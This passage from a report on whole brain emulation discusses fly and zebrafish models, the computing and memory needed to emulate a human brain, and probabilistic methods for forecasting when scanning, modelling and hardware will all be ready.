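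One of Eon's own advisers, Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, also objected. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, replied to the critics that uploading comes in degrees. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* answers that the 2024 model would then already have been a partial upload before Eon worked on it. By this report's definition, Eon's fly is not an emulation, because hand-made rules and trained controllers replace much of the fly's nervous system.

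The male fly connectome that Google Research and its partners released in September 2026 removes one of these obstacles, since it includes the nerve cord. *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) describes how programmers quickly used it to build hundreds of demonstrations, including a fly brain that seemed to play the virtual-reality game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find and found that most don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on a single song, barely used its visual input and couldn't play other songs. In other projects, a flexible trained program produced most of the behaviour and the connectome hardly mattered.

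### Predicting activity in a zebrafish

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so a microscope can record most of the brain at once. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a standard test of how well programs predict such recordings. Its data come from a larva whose connectome the team is now proofreading. They held its head still for two hours, showed it nine kinds of visual scene while it tried to swim, and recorded its neurons about once a second. A program receives either four seconds or four minutes of this activity and must predict the next half-minute for every neuron. Its score is the average absolute difference between predicted and recorded activity. The team kept one of the nine scenes only for testing, to measure how well programs predict activity in a situation they were not trained on.

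In the first results, most programs beat simple baselines such as repeating each neuron's recent average, but left plenty of room for improvement. The best of them worked directly on the video. Programs that worked on separate activity traces seemed to make little use of other neurons' activity, where the effects of wiring should show up.

ZAPBench tests forecasting, and a program could score well without reproducing any of the causes inside the fish. Its recordings measure calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, but one image per second is far too slow to show single spikes. ZAPBench will be most useful for emulation once the team finishes the fish's connectome, because modellers can then check whether knowing the wiring improves the forecasts, and by how much.

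### Mammals and the step from structure to function

Nobody can do the same for a mammal. Methods that record single neurons use either light or electrodes. Light reaches only a small part of a large, opaque brain, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Schons puts the current record at about one million mouse neurons, 20 times per second, or 20 million measurements per second. He estimates that a whole mouse brain would need 14 billion per second and a human brain 17.2 trillion, which is 860,000 times the record. A human subject would also have to accept surgery, and optical methods would require a genetic treatment that makes neurons glow when active.

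Modellers of mammalian brains will therefore have to infer what most neurons do from their appearance, connections and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning this relationship in small animals first. Researchers would record and perturb an animal's neurons, scan the same animal with molecular labels, and train a model to predict each neuron's behaviour from the scan. If the predictions held up on neurons the model had not seen, they would apply the method to mouse and then human scans.

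Some evidence suggests that neurons' function could be inferred from their structure. The fly model predicted a good deal from wiring and neurotransmitters alone. Eon Systems also cites work by Lappalainen and colleagues, who built a network from the wiring of 64 types of visual neuron in the fly, trained it on a visual task, and correctly predicted the activity of real neurons. But their network needed training on the task as well as the wiring, and in the worm experiments, signals differed from what the anatomy would predict. Hardly any datasets combine wiring and activity from the same animal, and those that do often lack molecular labels. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge.

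A method that works on flies may also transfer badly to other species. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar to one another and that wiring determines much of their function, whereas learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex. The method could therefore fail on the part of the human brain that people need to do a job. Researchers can test this on a small scale before scanning a whole brain, because they already have both recordings and wiring for a piece of mouse visual cortex.

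It is also unclear how exact the inferred values need to be. In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader argued that large brains should tolerate crude neuron models, since artificial neural networks keep working after engineers round off many of their connection strengths or delete many connections. Another replied that those errors are mostly independent and tend to cancel out, whereas a missing chemical signal would push every affected neuron in the same direction. For example, a tiny dose of LSD alters a person's whole mental state. The second argument seems stronger for current models, because their omissions mostly cause this kind of systematic error.

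### Why nobody can give a date

Researchers can estimate how many microscopes scanning would need and how many years it would take, though the estimates vary widely. No similar estimate exists for modelling. Nobody knows which molecules matter, how many experiments it would take to learn the plasticity rules, or whether rules from small animals will apply to people. More money would buy more recordings, but these might only show that the models need something else.

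Researchers also have no agreed test of success. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models on ten features, and none did well on all of them. They want tests to cover behaviour and responses to perturbation as well as predicted activity. After the Eon announcement, Carboncopies, a nonprofit that supports brain emulation research, also called for clear definitions and success criteria.

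Opinions vary widely on when a fruit fly will be emulated. Eon claimed in March 2026 to have uploaded one already, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse within two years. In May, an article from the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, estimated that full fly and zebrafish emulations were three to eight years away, which means 2029 to 2034. Much of the fly neuroscience community had thought an upload was probably decades away, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*.

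The Allen Institute's range is the most useful of these, but it covers animals with about 100,000 neurons, and a date for humans depends on what those emulations require. If they work with simple neuron models and a few molecular labels, modelling might be ready before anyone can scan a human brain. If they need hundreds of labels, researchers would need methods that can capture them all before scanning a human brain.

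## The computing power to run an emulation

Unlike modelling, computing power is fairly easy to estimate once someone has chosen a level of detail. AI companies already own machines that can do the arithmetic for a human brain at the level of neurons and synapses, although moving the data fast enough is still a problem. If an emulation had to track individual molecules, no existing computer would be nearly powerful enough.

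### Calculating the requirement

A computer simulates a brain in small steps of time. At each step it works out the new state of every synapse and neuron from the previous state. Synapses far outnumber neurons, so a good first estimate of the work is:

operations per second = synapses × updates per second × operations per update

Simulations typically update everything 10,000 times per second, or once every 0.1 milliseconds. With 170 trillion synapses, that makes 1.7 × 10¹⁸ synapse updates per second. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), puts the total for a human brain at about 10¹⁹ operations per second. That works out to about six operations per synapse update, which is plausible for a simple synapse whose effect rises and fades after each spike.

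The neurons themselves add very little to the computation. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the simple kind used in the fruit fly model, takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so 86 billion of them would take at most 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, less than a thousandth of the total.

Zanichelli and colleagues also consider a more detailed model, which divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley equations and has synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron takes from a few hundred to well over 1,000 operations per millisecond. If each compartment takes between 300 and 1,000, the neurons of a human brain need 1.3 to 4.3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, under 5% of what the synapses need. The detailed model therefore also needs around 10¹⁹ operations per second, and the exact total depends mostly on its synapses. If these took three times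 as many operations as simple synapses, the total would be about 3 × 10¹⁹.

According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, multi-compartment neurons take roughly 100 times as much computing as simple ones. That figure fits the neurons alone, but the total rises much less if most of the computing goes to simulating synapses.

Most of those synapse updates are unnecessary. Human neurons typically fire only 0.5 to 4 times per second at rest, and an event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. At four spikes per second, updating all the synapses takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons still need updating at every step because their voltages change continuously, so the choice of neuron model greatly affects how much computing power an event-driven simulation needs.

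The table gives the operations per second needed to emulate a human brain. Apart from the published 10¹⁹, the figures are rough calculations from the operation counts above.

| Neuron model | Updating every synapse at every step | Updating synapses only when spikes arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 10¹⁹ | Under 10¹⁶ |
| Five compartments | 1–3 × 10¹⁹ | 1–4 × 10¹⁷ |

Published figures disagree, probably because they are based on different synapse update rates. Schons gives one to ten million operations per second for each neuron, or about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain, but a footnote in the same essay gives 10¹⁹. For a mouse brain, the 2025 report gives about 10¹⁴, while its online summary gives 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵.

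Both the report's models leave out long-term plasticity, so neither could form new memories. They also leave out neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons respond) and non-neuronal cells. A learning rule such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity would probably add only a few operations per spike, but simulating the chemistry behind learning could add far more.

These figures are separate from estimates of how much computing power AI needs. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, investigated how much would be enough to match the brain's performance at tasks. An emulation may need much more, because it also has to reproduce the internal causes of that performance.

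### Memory and data movement

A human brain model needs 1 to 3 petabytes (1 to 3 million gigabytes) of working memory, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. That is 6 to 18 bytes per synapse, enough for one to four numbers at the precision they assume. The largest GPU they mention (a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most AI) has 288 gigabytes of memory, so just storing the model would take 3,500 to 10,400 of them.

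Fetching the model's numbers from memory is harder than storing them. A computer that reads the whole model 10,000 times per second has to move 10 to 30 million terabytes per second, or one to three bytes for every arithmetic operation. A GPU can do many operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so it would spend most of its time waiting for data.

The chips also have to exchange spikes. A neuron has about 2,000 synapses on average, and many of them lead to neurons stored on other chips. The cables between chips can carry only so much data per second, so chips often wait for one another.

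Engineers call this problem the memory wall, and it has worsened for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by a factor of 1.4. Over 20 years, those rates would make arithmetic about 59,000 times faster, memory 110 times and links 29 times. Memory capacity has lagged too. El Capitan, a current American supercomputer, does arithmetic about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

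Event-driven simulation would avoid much of this traffic, and some chips are designed for it. Intel's Hala Point, a system at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take about 75 such systems, but matching the number of synapses would take more than 1,300. Event-driven simulation also avoids less traffic in densely connected networks when many neurons fire at once, and most GPU software for simulating brains still lacks the functions needed to run it.

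### The Fudan simulation

Fudan University's 2024 simulation ran 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. Each GPU had 16 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 224 terabytes, which is less than a quarter of the lowest estimate of the memory needed to emulate a human brain. The simulation used a version of the integrate-and-fire neuron model with four types of receptor.

The model had about 560 synapses per neuron, which Schons rounds to 600. He says this is five to ten times too few, but if the brain has 170 trillion synapses in total, it is between three and four times too few.

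The team guessed the wiring from MRI scans of Jianfeng Feng, the mathematician who led the project. They divided his brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide and used a type of MRI that follows bundles of nerve fibres to estimate how likely neurons in one cube were to connect to neurons in another. They then filled in individual connections to match those probabilities.

The simulation ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time in tests at different firing rates. At the slowest speed, five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to simulate. Schons attributes the slowness mainly to communication between the GPUs, not to a lack of arithmetic speed.

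The team also compared the model's activity with blood-oxygen scans of Feng's brain and found a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. This is weak evidence that the model works like his brain, because the team had tuned the model to such scans, and each point in a scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons.

The Fudan simulation is more useful as a test of hardware. In 2021, a Japanese team simulated the 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum, with 5.4 trillion synapses, on a supercomputer with 82,944 nodes. Their simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. The Fudan model had almost nine times as many synapses and ran five to nine times faster. In 2026, Schons still considered the Fudan model the closest thing to a true human brain model.

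### Comparison with AI clusters

In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster called Colossus from 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. In theory it could do more than 10²⁰ operations per second, ten times the estimate for a human brain at the same numerical precision. xAI planned to roughly double the cluster within months, and AI companies have since built larger ones. Arithmetic speed is therefore no longer an obstacle to emulation at this level of detail.

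Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest neurons would take about 20,000 GPUs, which would still be moving data most of the time. Zanichelli and colleagues think real-time emulation of a human brain may be feasible in the "not-too-distant future", given enough work on software and event-driven methods.

Running one emulation is also much easier than running enough of them to matter economically. The 2026 memo estimates that each emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at up to five times real time. On those estimates, Colossus could run two to ten at once. Even at five times real time, which looks optimistic after the Fudan result, an hour of an emulated person's work would cost $4,000 to $16,000. That might be acceptable for a demonstration, but few employers would pay it.

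Computers also have to turn the scan into a wiring diagram before they can run an emulation. Schons says that processing a mouse brain scan on 1,000 GPUs would have taken 226 years in 2022, and that better software and chips have cut this to one or two years. If the work grows in proportion to volume, a human brain would take 2.4 to 4.8 million GPU-years, or 24 to 48 years on Colossus. Another hundredfold improvement would cut that to a few months. Without that improvement, preparing the emulation would take far more computing than running it for a year.

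Fitting the model's parameters could also take a lot of computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues give no general estimate for this step because the amount depends so heavily on the model, the data and the fitting method.

### How the level of detail changes the answer

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. Their storage estimates ranged from 5 × 10¹⁵ to about 10²⁸ bits. Colossus's peak of 10²⁰ operations per second covers only the lowest third of the speed range, measured in powers of ten.

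Zanichelli and colleagues note that highly realistic models might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500 compartments, each taking 1,000 operations per millisecond, the neurons would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Colossus could in theory perform that many, although the model would also need more memory.

The top of the 2008 range, 10³⁰, is out of reach because it is ten billion times Colossus's peak. If arithmetic speed kept tripling every two years, closing that gap would take about 42 years, and the trend may not last that long.

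Simulating every atom looks even less realistic. Atomic simulations usually cover trillionths to billionths of a second of activity, or a few millionths on the most powerful machines, but many important processes in an ion channel take milliseconds or longer. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even a single neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect atomic simulations to help by supplying parameters for simpler models.

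The calculations above cover level 4 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale and a version of level 5 that needs relatively little computing. Level 6, the most detailed level in the range that the 2007 workshop favoured, also tracks small molecules, so it would need more computing than any of the models in the table.

If level 4 or 5 is enough, computing power is largely no longer an obstacle to emulation. In Sandberg's 2014 model, hardware was most often the last requirement to arrive, but AI companies have since paid for the necessary machines for their own reasons, and a well-funded emulation project could rent or copy them. The project would still have to solve the data-movement problem, but engineers can work on that while scanning and modelling are unfinished. The date of emulation would then depend mainly on scanning and modelling. But if experiments show that molecular detail is necessary,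 computing power could again become the last requirement, and scanning and modelling would also get harder.

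## How needing every requirement delays the arrival date

Brain emulation can't arrive until its last requirement is met, so forecasters must combine several uncertain dates into one. Needing every requirement does delay arrival, but the length of the delay depends more on how late the slowest requirement is likely to be and how uncertain the dates are than on how many requirements there are.

### Multiplying probabilities for a fixed year

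Suppose scanning, modelling and computing power each have a 50% chance of being ready by some year. If they are independent, meaning news about one would not change the odds for the others, the chance that all three are ready is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

Project managers call this problem merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of a project that ends with an electrical test and a plumbing test. If each has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%. A third test with the same odds lowers it to 22%.

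The guidance also describes a Coast Guard ship whose delivery milestone had 57 tasks leading directly into it. If each task had a 99% chance of being on time, independently of the rest, the milestone would have only a 56% chance of being on time. Managers had listed a single risk in a review of the programme, although the schedule soon afterwards still had 3,920 activities remaining.

The product rule gives the probability of having all the requirements by a particular year, and that probability changes quickly from year to year. By the time each of emulation's three requirements has an 80% chance of being ready, the chance of having all three is 51%. At 90% each, it is 73%. A figure such as 12.5% can therefore make emulation sound remote when it might arrive only a decade or two later than its individual requirements.

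### Finding the latest of several dates

To get a date instead of a probability, one can treat each requirement's arrival date as uncertain and take the latest:

T_emulation = max(T_scanning, T_modelling, T_computing)

This maximum rule is the product rule applied to every year at once. Emulation is possible by year t only if all three requirements are ready by then, so with independent dates:

P(T_emulation ≤ t) = P(T_scanning ≤ t) × P(T_modelling ≤ t) × P(T_computing ≤ t)

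In the simplest case, three independent dates each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same average and standard deviation s. The latest of the three then falls on average 0.85s after the shared average. The exact multiplier is 3/(2√π). *FAQ/eorder*, a page on the CBU statistics Wiki from a Cambridge brain research unit, gives the same value to two decimal places. If s is 15 years, the conjunction delay is 12.7 years.

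The delay arises because an early result on one requirement can't make up for a late result on another. If scanning is ten years early and modelling is ten years late, emulation is at least ten years late. Without uncertainty there would be no delay. If three requirements were all certain to arrive in 2050, emulation would arrive in 2050 too.

Each additional requirement adds less delay than the one before. With s at 15 years, the delay is 8.5 years for two equal requirements, 12.7 for three and 23 for ten.

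### A worked example with two requirements

In practice, one requirement will probably be slower than the others. Suppose computing power is already good enough, modelling arrives in 2055 on average with a standard deviation of 15 years, and scanning arrives in 2045 on average with a standard deviation of 10 years. These numbers are invented to show the calculation.

Clark's formula gives the average of the later of two normal dates. Palmer, Hill and Scheding (2016), in *Modelling resource contention in multi-robot task allocation problems with uncertain timing*, use it to work out when a robot can start a job if it may have to wait for another robot to finish. For independent dates with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the formula is:

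a = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

β = (μ₁ − μ₂) / a

average of the later date = μ₁Φ(β) + μ₂Φ(−β) + aφ(β)

Here φ(β) is the height of the standard bell curve at β, and Φ(β) is the area under the curve to the left of β. With modelling as the first date, a is 18.0 years and β is 0.555. That makes Φ(β) 0.710, Φ(−β) 0.290 and φ(β) 0.342, so the average date of emulation is:

2055 × 0.710 + 2045 × 0.290 + 18.0 × 0.342 ≈ 2058.3

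The conjunction delay is therefore 3.3 years, measured from modelling's average date of 2055. In 71% of cases modelling finishes last, so also needing a scan adds no delay. In the other 29%, scanning finishes an average of 11.3 years after modelling. Averaged over all cases, that delay is 0.29 × 11.3 = 3.3 years.

The product rule gives the probabilities for particular years:

| Year | Modelling ready | Scanning ready | Both ready |
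|---|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 25% | 50% | 13% |
| 2055 | 50% | 84% | 42% |
| 2065 | 75% | 98% | 73% |
| 2075 | 91% | 99.9% | 91% |

By 2065, scanning hardly affects the result, and the chance of emulation is almost the same as the chance that modelling is ready.

*Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (2026), which applies Clark's formula to maps of ground height, gives an expression for how far the expected maximum exceeds the larger of the two averages. This excess is the conjunction delay, which in the notation above is a[φ(β) − βΦ(−β)]. It is largest when the two averages are equal and shrinks towards zero as the gap between them grows. The next table shows the effect of changing one input in the example.

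| Change to the example | Average date of emulation | Conjunction delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2058.3 | 3.3 |
| Modelling averages 2065 | 2066.2 | 1.2 |
| Scanning averages 2055 | 2062.2 | 7.2 |
| Modelling has a standard deviation of 30 years | 2063.2 | 8.2 |
| A third requirement has the same average and spread as scanning | 2059.9 | 4.9 |

Making modelling ten years slower postpones emulation by about eight years, while adding a new requirement as hard as scanning postpones it by less than two. So a forecaster should spend more effort on estimating when the slowest requirement will be met than on counting requirements. The delay from needing every requirement is smallest when one is clearly the hardest, because the others will usually be ready by the time it is met.

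Doubling the uncertainty about modelling matters too, and nobody has a good estimate of when modelling will be ready. But 8.2 years is too high, because a bell curve that wide implies a 17% chance that modelling was ready before 2026, and it wasn't. A more realistic distribution would have a long tail of late dates and none before 2026. All these figures also assume that the dates are independent. The delay is smaller if they tend to move together, as the next section discusses.

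### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg's 2014 model applies the maximum rule by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing random values for the unknowns, working out the result and repeating the process many times. GAO describes this as an accepted way to estimate how long a project will take. Each run of Sandberg's model has six steps:

1. Draw a level of detail at random, centred on models that include neurons' detailed electrical behaviour, and convert it into the computing power needed.
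2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a curve for how much computing a dollar will buy in future. Emulation's hardware date is the year when the budget first buys enough.
4. Draw a year within the next 30 when researchers begin serious work on scanning whole brains and interpreting the scans.
5. Add the time that scanning takes, with an average of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, and separately the time that neuroscience takes, with a standard deviation of 30. If a scanning time comes out negative, drop the minus sign.
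6. Take the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates.

Sandberg based the ten-year figure for scanning on how long it took to sequence the human genome. His neuroscience requirement includes software for tracing neurons in the images, which this report counts as part of scanning. He thought progress in neuroscience was probably impossible to estimate, because researchers would have to do much of the work before they knew what kind of problem they had.

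He generated 100,000 scenarios. Among those in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064. A quarter of the dates fell before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Only 2.4% fell before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

For the curves in step 3, Sandberg took random samples from Koh and Magee's 2006 data on the history of computing and fitted an S-shaped curve to each sample, so computing per dollar rises quickly and then levels off. He also tried an older dataset by the economist William Nordhaus, and exponential curves, which never level off.

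| Computing data and curve | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Hardware never good enough | Last requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee, levelling off | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Nordhaus, levelling off | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% | Hardware 32%, neuroscience 51%, scanning 17% |
| Exponential | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None | Usually hardware |

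The dates in the table leave out scenarios in which emulation never arrives. When those are included, the chance of emulation by 2064 with Koh and Magee's data is about 40% rather than 50%. With the Nordhaus data, the chance is about 25% by 2059 and never rises above 49%. The Nordhaus median is earlier even though emulation never arrives in more of its scenarios, partly because the calculation excludes many scenarios with slow hardware progress.

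*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still quotes a 50% probability of emulation by 2064. It credits the figure to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap instead of the 2014 model, and it omits that the figure assumes emulation will eventually arrive.

Which requirement comes last also affects how much warning people get. If it is hardware, researchers can emulate small animals first, which would warn people that a human emulation is coming. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could come suddenly after years of little visible progress. By then computers might be so cheap that people could run huge numbers of emulations at once. In some of Sandberg's scenarios, $1 million pays for billions of them, although he was unsure how seriously to take such cases.

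### Hanson's objection to the floor on computing costs

Robin Hanson, who had encouraged Sandberg to build the model, objected to a version that used the Nordhaus data, in which the cost of computing levels off near a permanent floor by about 2040. Hanson accepted that physics sets limits and that costs might fall more slowly in future. But he found it very implausible that they would soon stop falling for good while artificial computing was still more expensive than biological brains, which are probably far from the cheapest possible design. He also objected that project budgets never grow in the model, which seems to imply that the economy stops growing too.

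The objection is strong against scenarios in which hardware never becomes good enough. Sandberg warned against treating the 20% figure as a serious limit on the probability of emulation. But removing the floor doesn't necessarily bring emulation closer. Sandberg's exponential curves have no floor, but their median is still 2115 because they follow the slower long-term trend in computing and miss the faster growth after 2000. The choice of curve moves the median by about 50 years, far more than any conjunction delay calculated above.

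### Inputs that are now out of date

The hardware inputs are the most outdated. Sandberg assumed that an emulation project would have to buy its computers on a budget of at most $1 billion, but AI companies have since built machines large enough for a moderately detailed human emulation. At the prices in the 2026 memo on AI strategy, renting enough chips to run one emulation for a year would cost roughly $175 million to $700 million. Between 5% and 25% of Sandberg's scenarios have a budget that large.

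Sandberg also counted only arithmetic, reasoning that computers would very probably have enough storage many years before they had enough speed. But Zanichelli and colleagues now consider data movement the main constraint, so a new version of the model would need a separate date for when computers can move data fast enough.

Scanning looks slower than Sandberg assumed. If work was equally likely to start in any of the 30 years after 2014, his inputs put human scanning in about 2041 on average. No project to scan a whole human brain at synaptic resolution has started yet, and spreading the start evenly over the rest of that period moves the average to about 2047, close to the mid-2040s implied by Schons's optimistic forecast. Sandberg's model also has no budget limit for scanning, a gap he acknowledged. Schons's estimate of about $100 billion for the first human connectome suggests that money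 could delay scanning for longer than computing power.

Faster hardware brings emulation forward, while a later start and an expensive scan push it back. These changes also make the result depend more on the neuroscience input, which was the least certain in 2014 and still is. For these reasons, 2064 is a poor forecast to use today, although the maximum rule behind it is sound. Sandberg said to take the model's predictions with "a great deal of salt", because most of its inputs were his own guesses.

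### Errors in judging combined events

People who guess instead of calculating tend to underestimate how much the odds fall when several things must all happen. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman discussed an experiment in which Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between betting on a single event with a 50% chance and betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red. Most preferred the seven draws, although the chance of drawing red every time was only 48%. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the probability of one step and don't adjust it far enough. They expected the same error to make people too optimistic about whether complex projects will succeed or finish on time.

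*Unlikely Conjunctions* (1985), a study from the Oregon research group Decision Research, tested how people estimate the probability that three independent events all happen. Emulation also has three requirements. Fewer than half the participants consistently followed the rule that a combination can't be more probable than its least likely part. As a group, participants greatly overestimated the probability of the combinations, and even those who followed the rule tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities. So someone who guesses a date for emulation without considering the requirements separately will probably guess too early.

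Explicit multiplication can lead to the opposite error, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a reply to Yudkowsky, quotes his three complaints:

- People multiply the probability of each stage as it looks today, when they should ask how likely it is given that all the earlier stages succeeded.
- They overlook alternative routes that would make some stages unnecessary.
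- They give most stages a middling probability, so a long enough list makes anything look nearly impossible.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage would have given Trump less than a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination. Yudkowsky objected that Silver had probably not imagined how his own opinion of Trump would change after seeing him pass the first few stages.

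If a forecaster gives each of the twenty capabilities in Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation roadmap a 90% chance of being ready by some year, multiplying the chances gives 12%, about the same as three requirements at 50%. Lowering each chance to 80% reduces the product to about 1%, roughly a tenth of what it was.

Yudkowsky had also criticised Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities throughout. For example, he thought it unlikely that running a revived person as a simulation would cost too much, because a world that had passed the earlier stages would very probably have cheap computers. He admitted that fully imagining such a world is hard, and that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.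 But he thought that listing the steps helps people avoid overoptimistic plans, and he pointed out that businesses predict sales reasonably well by multiplying the share of customers who complete each step.

The first error affects forecasters who judge emulation as a whole, and the second affects those who multiply a long list of guesses. Forecasters can reduce both errors by using a few requirements and a range of dates for each. Suppose someone adds a step to the worked example, such as staining the tissue evenly, with an average date of 2035 and a standard deviation of 5 years. The maximum rule postpones emulation by about six weeks, because the new step is almost always finished before the others. The product rule would give the same answer if the forecaster used the correct probabilities, but a casual guess of 80% for the new step would cut the chance of emulation by a fifth.

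Yudkowsky's point about alternative routes applies only partly to emulation. Every route needs a scan of some kind, but the requirements can partly substitute for one another. A forecast that fixes the level of detail in advance leaves out these trade-offs and may give too late a date for emulation.

### Requirements that forecasts leave out

A short list of requirements may also leave out a bottleneck, meaning a slow technology that holds up everything else. Alstott (2014) argued in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that emulation depends on a complex network of technologies and that most forecasts consider only a fraction of it. Under the maximum rule, an omission can only make a forecast too early, because adding a requirement never makes the latest date earlier.

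The slower the missing requirement, the larger the error. Leaving out the staining step makes the estimate six weeks too early. But if the worked example had left out a requirement with an average date of 2065 and a standard deviation of 15 years, the correct date for emulation would be about 2070 instead of 2058, a larger error than leaving out all the easy steps together would cause.

Forecasts of when emulation will arrive often leave out a requirement. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, summarises the constraints on emulation as scanning technology, computing resources and hardware. It doesn't mention models of neurons and synapses, which may well be the last requirement to be met. Sandberg calculated how much electricity emulations would use and found that some of his scenarios needed more than the world produces, but in his model a shortage of electricity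 can't delay the arrival date.

Alstott also argued that researchers can predict bottlenecks even from noisy forecasts. The worked example supports this, because modelling is the last requirement met in 71% of cases even though both dates are very uncertain. If the average dates were 30 years apart instead of 10, modelling would be last in 95% of cases.

Researchers who identify the bottleneck early can see where their work would bring emulation forward most. In the worked example, getting scanning ready ten years sooner brings emulation forward by only two years, while doing the same for modelling brings it forward by six.

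## Whether the requirements are correlated

The delays calculated so far assume that scanning, modelling and computing power arrive independently. They probably won't, because some influences could speed up or slow down several of them at once. The correlation between two uncertain dates, r, measures how closely they move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At r = 0, knowing that scanning will be early doesn't help a forecaster predict when modelling will arrive. At r = 1, the two dates move together perfectly, and when r is negative, an early date for one makes a late date for the other more likely.

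Nobody has measured these correlations. A correlation between 0.2 and 0.5 for scanning and modelling seems reasonable. In the two-requirement example, that would cut the conjunction delay from 3.3 years to between 1.7 and 2.7 years.

### The level of detail

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation must capture, and the answer affects every requirement. If simple neuron models and a few molecular labels are enough, staff can stain the tissue fewer times, modellers have fewer parameters to fit, and existing computers can run the emulation. If an emulation must track hundreds of kinds of molecule, the staining, fitting and computing all get harder. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that finding out how complex the models must be will also settle how much data and computing power the project needs.

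An invented example shows how strong the link could be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a coarse level is enough. If it is, each requirement has an 80% chance of being ready by some year, and if it isn't, each has a 20% chance. Each requirement then has a 50% chance overall. The chance that all three are ready is half of 0.8³ plus half of 0.2³, or 26%, about twice the 12.5% for independent requirements. This is equivalent to a correlation of just over 0.5.

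The real link is probably weaker. Tracing the thinnest axons takes roughly the same microscope resolution whatever neuron model people choose. Choosing between simple neurons and five-compartment neurons also makes little difference to the computing power needed if the computer updates every synapse at every step. The differences become large when a model has to track molecules. A finer level of detail may also require less theory, which would make modelling easier where scanning and computing get harder. That effect alone would make the correlation negative.

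Sandberg's 2014 simulation includes only part of this. Each run draws a level of detail at random, but the level changes only the computing power needed. A very fine level makes hardware arrive late or never but doesn't change the scanning and neuroscience dates. In reality, it would also give microscopists many more molecules to record, so the simulation understates how often all the requirements would be late together.

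### Funding and people

Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues think the total is probably below 5,000 even with neighbouring fields included. In a field this small, one large donation or one cancelled government programme could affect progress in scanning and modelling at the same time.

In a survey at a 2024 workshop in Berkeley, participants' answers about the main barrier to emulation research included a lack of funding, expert knowledge, and start-ups or paradigms to guide the work (Rao, 2024, *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*). Any of these could hold back both scanning and modelling.

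Some projects also pay for scanning and modelling data together. The team that recorded a zebrafish larva's brain and then scanned it has spent more than $10 million since 2019. Schons wants about $100 million for a production line that would do this for several insect or fish brains. He also sketches a "Brain Fab", a facility for human emulation with departments for imaging, recording, animals and computing. If a funder built one, scanning and modelling would both speed up.

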